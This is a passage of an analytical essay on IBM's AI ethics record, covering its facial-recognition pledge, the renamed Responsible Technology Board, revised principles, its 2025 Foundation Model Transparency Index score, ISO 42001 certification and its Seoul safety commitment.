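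IBM's spokesman, Imtiaz Mufti, denied any conflict. He said IBM still did not offer general-purpose facial recognition and that the platform "is not used in mass surveillance". It helps police and immigration services identify suspects using a database of fingerprints and photos, he said, and it cannot accept video, which a system would typically need to pick faces out of a crowd.

The three premises are true, but they prove that IBM broke its promise only if the platform also counts as "general purpose". Biometric Update points out that an IBM policy paper uses the term without defining it. The term could mean an off-the-shelf product that any customer can buy and use for any purpose. A system built for one ministry would then not be general purpose, and IBM would have kept its promise. But the term could also mean software that identifies people for many purposes, and a platform that serves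 passport offices, asylum officials and the police seems to fit that definition.

The first reading seems more natural. It also fits IBM's earlier policy paper, in which Montgomery and Hagemann presented searching for suspects as a legitimate use of one-to-many matching. IBM had never said that all such matching was wrong. Mahmoudi's objection doesn't depend on the definition, but it is more an objection to the technology than a charge of inconsistency.

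Krishna's second commitment, on mass surveillance, is harder to settle. Mufti's point about video is valid, because Padilla's warning was about a system that finds faces in a crowd. But a government can also carry out extensive surveillance with still pictures if it holds enough of them and searches them often enough. "Suspects" is also too narrow a word for the people in the collections, since most people who apply for a passport or a visa are not suspected of anything. The notice does not specify whether police will be able to search those people's photos, and that matters more than whether the platform accepts video.

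Amazon and Microsoft made promises that outsiders can check more easily than IBM's, because each names a product and a customer. Amazon barred police departments from using its face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and Microsoft prohibits the use of its Azure face service by or for state and local police in the United States. Both promises have obvious gaps, and Microsoft's would not have stopped a sale to the Home Office.

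IBM's post containing Krishna's letter also disappeared from its website, apparently in early 2022, according to TechSpot. The removal is weak evidence that IBM changed its mind, because it came more than a year before the platform contract and IBM may just have been removing old pages.

IBM probably kept to the wording of its first commitment, but not to what many people understood by it in 2020. IBM could have prevented much of the misunderstanding by defining two words.

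The AI Ethics Board would have been the natural body to define them. Its procedure is meant to catch high-risk projects such as a face-matching system for police and immigration officials, and it can refuse a client. Montgomery credited the board with a central part in the 2020 withdrawal, yet neither the award notice nor Mufti's published reply mentions a review of the platform. The board may have approved the contract with conditions, but Mufti cited no ruling and defended the platform by pointing to its technical limits.

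## IBM's revised principles and its transparency scores

Krishna's 2020 letter ruled out any use of technology that conflicted with IBM's "values and principles". IBM has since rewritten the principles and renamed the board that interprets them. In December 2025, IBM received the highest score so far in a Stanford-led index of how much AI developers disclose about their models.

### A new name and a new co-chair

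The AI Ethics Board is now the Responsible Technology Board. Betsy Greytok and Francesca Rossi co-chair it, with Greytok in Christina Montgomery's former position.

IBM does not say when Greytok took over from Montgomery or when the board was renamed. Montgomery was still chairing the board when she attended an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *IBM Vice President*, and IBM's *AI ethics* web page still listed her as co-chair that September, so Greytok took over after that. IBM used the board's old name in a report it wrote in mid-2025, but by February 2026 it described the board as "now named the IBM Responsible Technology Board". The new name therefore probably dates from the second half of 2025 or the first weeks of 2026.

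IBM now names quantum computing as one of the technologies the board covers. The board's scope has grown less than the new name suggests, because in 2024 it already covered "AI and other technologies".

The mission statement has changed too. In 2024 it included "decision-making", and IBM added that the board assessed uses that raised ethical concerns. The current statement lists "governance, standards and practical application of principles" and omits both. This is probably just a change of wording, because IBM's page on the board's fifth anniversary, which uses the new name, still credits the board with decision-making. The change would matter a great deal if the board had lost its power to refuse a project. Greytok and Rossi compare governance to the brakes on a car, which "aren't there to stop us" but let us drive faster.

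### The principles and pillars compared

The table compares the principles and pillars of 2021 with those on IBM's website in 2026, mostly in shortened form.

| Subject | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | AI should augment human intelligence | Technology should augment human capabilities |
| Data | Data and insights belong to their creator | Technology should be based on responsible data governance |
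| Openness | AI must be transparent and explainable, and must mitigate harmful bias | Technology should be open and transparent |
| Explainability | A separate pillar | Part of the transparency pillar |
| Fairness | The system avoids discrimination and unequal treatment | The system operates fairly and follows relevant human values |
| Robustness | The system withstands deliberate attacks | The system also copes with abnormal data and unpredictable AI systems, and is accurate |
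| Privacy | Companies collect only necessary data, and consumers control its use | The system safeguards privacy and data rights, and respects copyright |
| Impact dimensions | None | Human agency, societal wellbeing, environmental sustainability |

Several of these changes are only changes in wording. The word "technology" suits a board that also covers quantum computing. Explainability is no longer a separate pillar, but IBM still wants its systems to provide explanations.

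Other changes reflect developments in AI since 2021, when IBM wrote mainly about models that predict or recommend. The 2026 pillars also cover systems that generate text or carry out tasks, so "human value alignment" includes not producing hateful content or taking harmful actions. IBM also wants systems to notify users when they are dealing with an AI.

The new data principle makes a different commitment from the old one. IBM explained the old principle in 2024 as "IBM clients' data is their data", and a client could tell whether IBM had kept to that. It is much harder to tell whether a company has broken a promise to be "responsible", since the company largely decides what the word means. But the new principle covers how IBM collects data, which the old one did not, so it would at least have applied to the people in the Flickr photographs.

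IBM's clients may not have lost much. In 2025 the terms of watsonx, IBM's AI platform for businesses, stated that IBM did not use clients' work to improve its models and claimed no ownership of what the models produced, and clients can enforce contract terms more easily than principles.

IBM has weakened the wording of its transparency principle. In 2024 it wrote that companies "must" be clear about who trains their AI systems, what data they use and what goes into an algorithm's recommendations. It now writes that information about a technology "should be available to encourage trust", without listing those items. The privacy pillar no longer includes the promise to collect only necessary data, although by 2024 IBM had added a privacy toolkit that the 2021 accounts did not mention.

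The impact dimensions are new as a group, but human agency and benefit to society were already themes of the old principles. Environmental sustainability is the new theme. IBM defines it as technology that is "intentionally efficient to drive high-impact, long-term value and sustainable growth", a definition that doesn't mention energy, water or emissions and isn't specific to the environment.

### How the transparency index works

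Outsiders have measured IBM's transparency more thoroughly than its adherence to any other principle. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop foundation models, large AI models that can serve as the basis for many products. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions since 2023.

The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has 100 indicators, each a question worth one point. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself and its release, and 36 concern how people use it and how the company monitors that use. A company gets the point if its answer contains the information the indicator requires.

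IBM wrote its own report on Granite 3.3, a language model that anyone can download. Six other companies did the same for their models, and the researchers compiled reports on six more companies from public sources. Two researchers scored each answer independently, agreed on 89.4% of the scores, and settled the rest by discussion. The companies then saw their draft scores and could clarify or add information. Scores rose by nearly ten points on average.

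This procedure favours companies that take part, because a company can reveal things in its own report that it has never published. These reports scored about twice as high on average as the ones the researchers compiled, though secretive companies may also be less willing to write a report, which would explain some of the gap. IBM evidently prepared its report carefully, because almost all of its answers follow the format of the researchers' sample answers.

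### IBM's score

IBM scored 95, ten points above the previous record. Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, came second with 72. The average for the 13 companies was about 40, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. This appears to be the latest edition as of early December 2026, so IBM's current score measures its openness about a model from April 2025.

In 2024 IBM scored 64 and the average was 58. Stanford University (2025) acknowledges that the two years are not strictly comparable, because the researchers changed the indicators for the first time in 2025. Fifty-five were new, 36 were adapted from old ones and nine stayed the same. The average also fell partly because four companies with low scores joined the index. Still, the researchers had made several indicators stricter, and scores fell for seven of the nine companies they assessed in both years. IBM almost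 certainly became more open relative to its competitors, though nobody can say by how much.

IBM got all 34 points for disclosing what goes into a model, the area in which most developers disclose least. It was the only company to name the sources of its licensed data, which were OntoChem IT Solutions, Webhose, IEEE and Scale. It also put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million. Of that, $4 million went to processing data and $2 million each to searching for good training settings, the final main training run and later training. Writer was the only other company to publish a cost.

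Wan and colleagues suggest a commercial reason for such openness. A business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of the model's risks, so it wants to know about the training data and safety tests. The three highest scorers sell mainly to businesses, but so does Amazon, which scored 39, and the researchers conclude that openness depends mostly on how much each company cares about it. IBM may also have less to hide than some, because developers whose models are thought to use the most computing power disclose the least about that use.

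### The five points IBM missed

Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* (CRFM is the university's Center for Research on Foundation Models) contains all of IBM's answers with the scorers' comments. IBM missed the points for:

- the overlap between the model's training data and the questions in its capability tests;
- the code and prompts with which outsiders could repeat tests of its safety training;
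- the countries where people use the model;
- the five businesses that use it most;
- how often IBM enforces its acceptable use policy.

No company got the points for overlap between training data and test questions or for repeatable tests of safety training. Overlap matters because a model may do well on questions it saw in training. IBM had not measured overlap for Granite 3 but promised to do so for Granite 4.

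The missing enforcement figures matter most for the ethics board's work. Clients who use Granite through watsonx agree not to use it for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic human rights, which is almost exactly the list in Krishna's 2020 letter. IBM has made part of that letter's promise a contract term. For enforcement, it mentions self-reporting of high-risk activity by clients and suspension after violations, but it doesn't publish how often either happens. The restrictions also don't apply to people who download Granite under its open-source licence.

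### What a point is worth

IBM earned some of its points for questions where it could not provide the information requested. The researchers allow this when a company explains what it lacks and why. IBM got three points for stating that it had no data on how outsiders use Granite, and two more for similar answers about products and their users. It named no government contracts because it could not identify customers without their consent, but it still got the point for disclosing its largest ones. When IBM said it lacked the usage data to identify its largest business users, the scorers refused the point because it could have ranked its clients by revenue.

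The scoring rules can produce odd results. IBM gave the same answer to two questions about its safety training, explaining that it had not measured the model's risks beforehand because a model at that stage can't sensibly take the tests. The scorers accepted this answer for only one of them. Wan and colleagues are also too generous in listing IBM as one of three companies that published evaluations of how well their safety measures work.

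A point also doesn't mean that the figures are right. IBM reported that it trained Granite 3.0 8B on 768 chips for 120 days, using 832,102 chip-hours. Running continuously, 768 chips would use that many hours in about 45 days. Pauses in the training or something else may explain the difference, but IBM didn't give an explanation and still got the points. Many of its other figures are also for Granite 3.0, although the index lists Granite 3.3 as the model it scored.

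IBM's safety threshold may be the most useful disclosure for judging its conduct. IBM holds back a model that averages less than 0.8 on AttaQ, a collection of prompts meant to provoke harmful answers in seven categories, including violence, discrimination and leaks of personal information. Granite 3.0 8B averaged about 0.85. IBM's researchers created the test and IBM chose the threshold, but the prompts are public, so others can repeat the test and check whether a model should have passed.

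The index doesn't measure whether Granite is safe, and a company could score well by fully describing a dangerous model. It also doesn't cover the board's rulings on client projects. IBM got a point because the board reviews Granite models before release and gives the developers "feedback and development considerations". That sounds like advice, and IBM didn't say whether the board could stop a release.

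### The ISO certificate

IBM's management system for its Granite language models is also certified under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023 for the policies, processes and safeguards an organisation uses to manage AI. Gauthier and Leist, who both work for IBM, report the accredited certification in *IBM becomes first major open-source AI model developer to earn ISO 42001*. The outside auditor, Schellman, had direct access to the training data, according to IBM's transparency report.

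The audit gives some independent support to IBM's account of its procedures, but it covers only how IBM manages one family of models. It doesn't cover facial recognition contracts, and IBM could hold the certificate and still make a poor decision about a client.

### The Seoul safety framework

IBM and other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) commits signatories to publishing a safety framework focused on severe risks by the next summit, held in France in February 2025.

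IBM published *Trustworthy AI at scale* on 7 February 2025, days before that summit. The document described how the company's AI governance and culture supported responsible development and claimed that they matched the "core objectives" of the Seoul commitments. METR, an organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI, did not count it as a frontier safety policy. Its *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one and mentions IBM separately, as having "summarized its existing AI governance".

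So IBM met the deadline, but probably not with the kind of framework it had promised. Its published release threshold doesn't make up for this, because none of the seven AttaQ categories is specifically about catastrophic harm, though "harmful information" might cover some of it. IBM could reply that Granite models are small and meant for lower-risk work, which is how it explained to the Stanford researchers why it has no way to detect text written by Granite. That may well be true, but a short framework could have explained why Granite doesn't pose severe risks and what would change IBM's mind.
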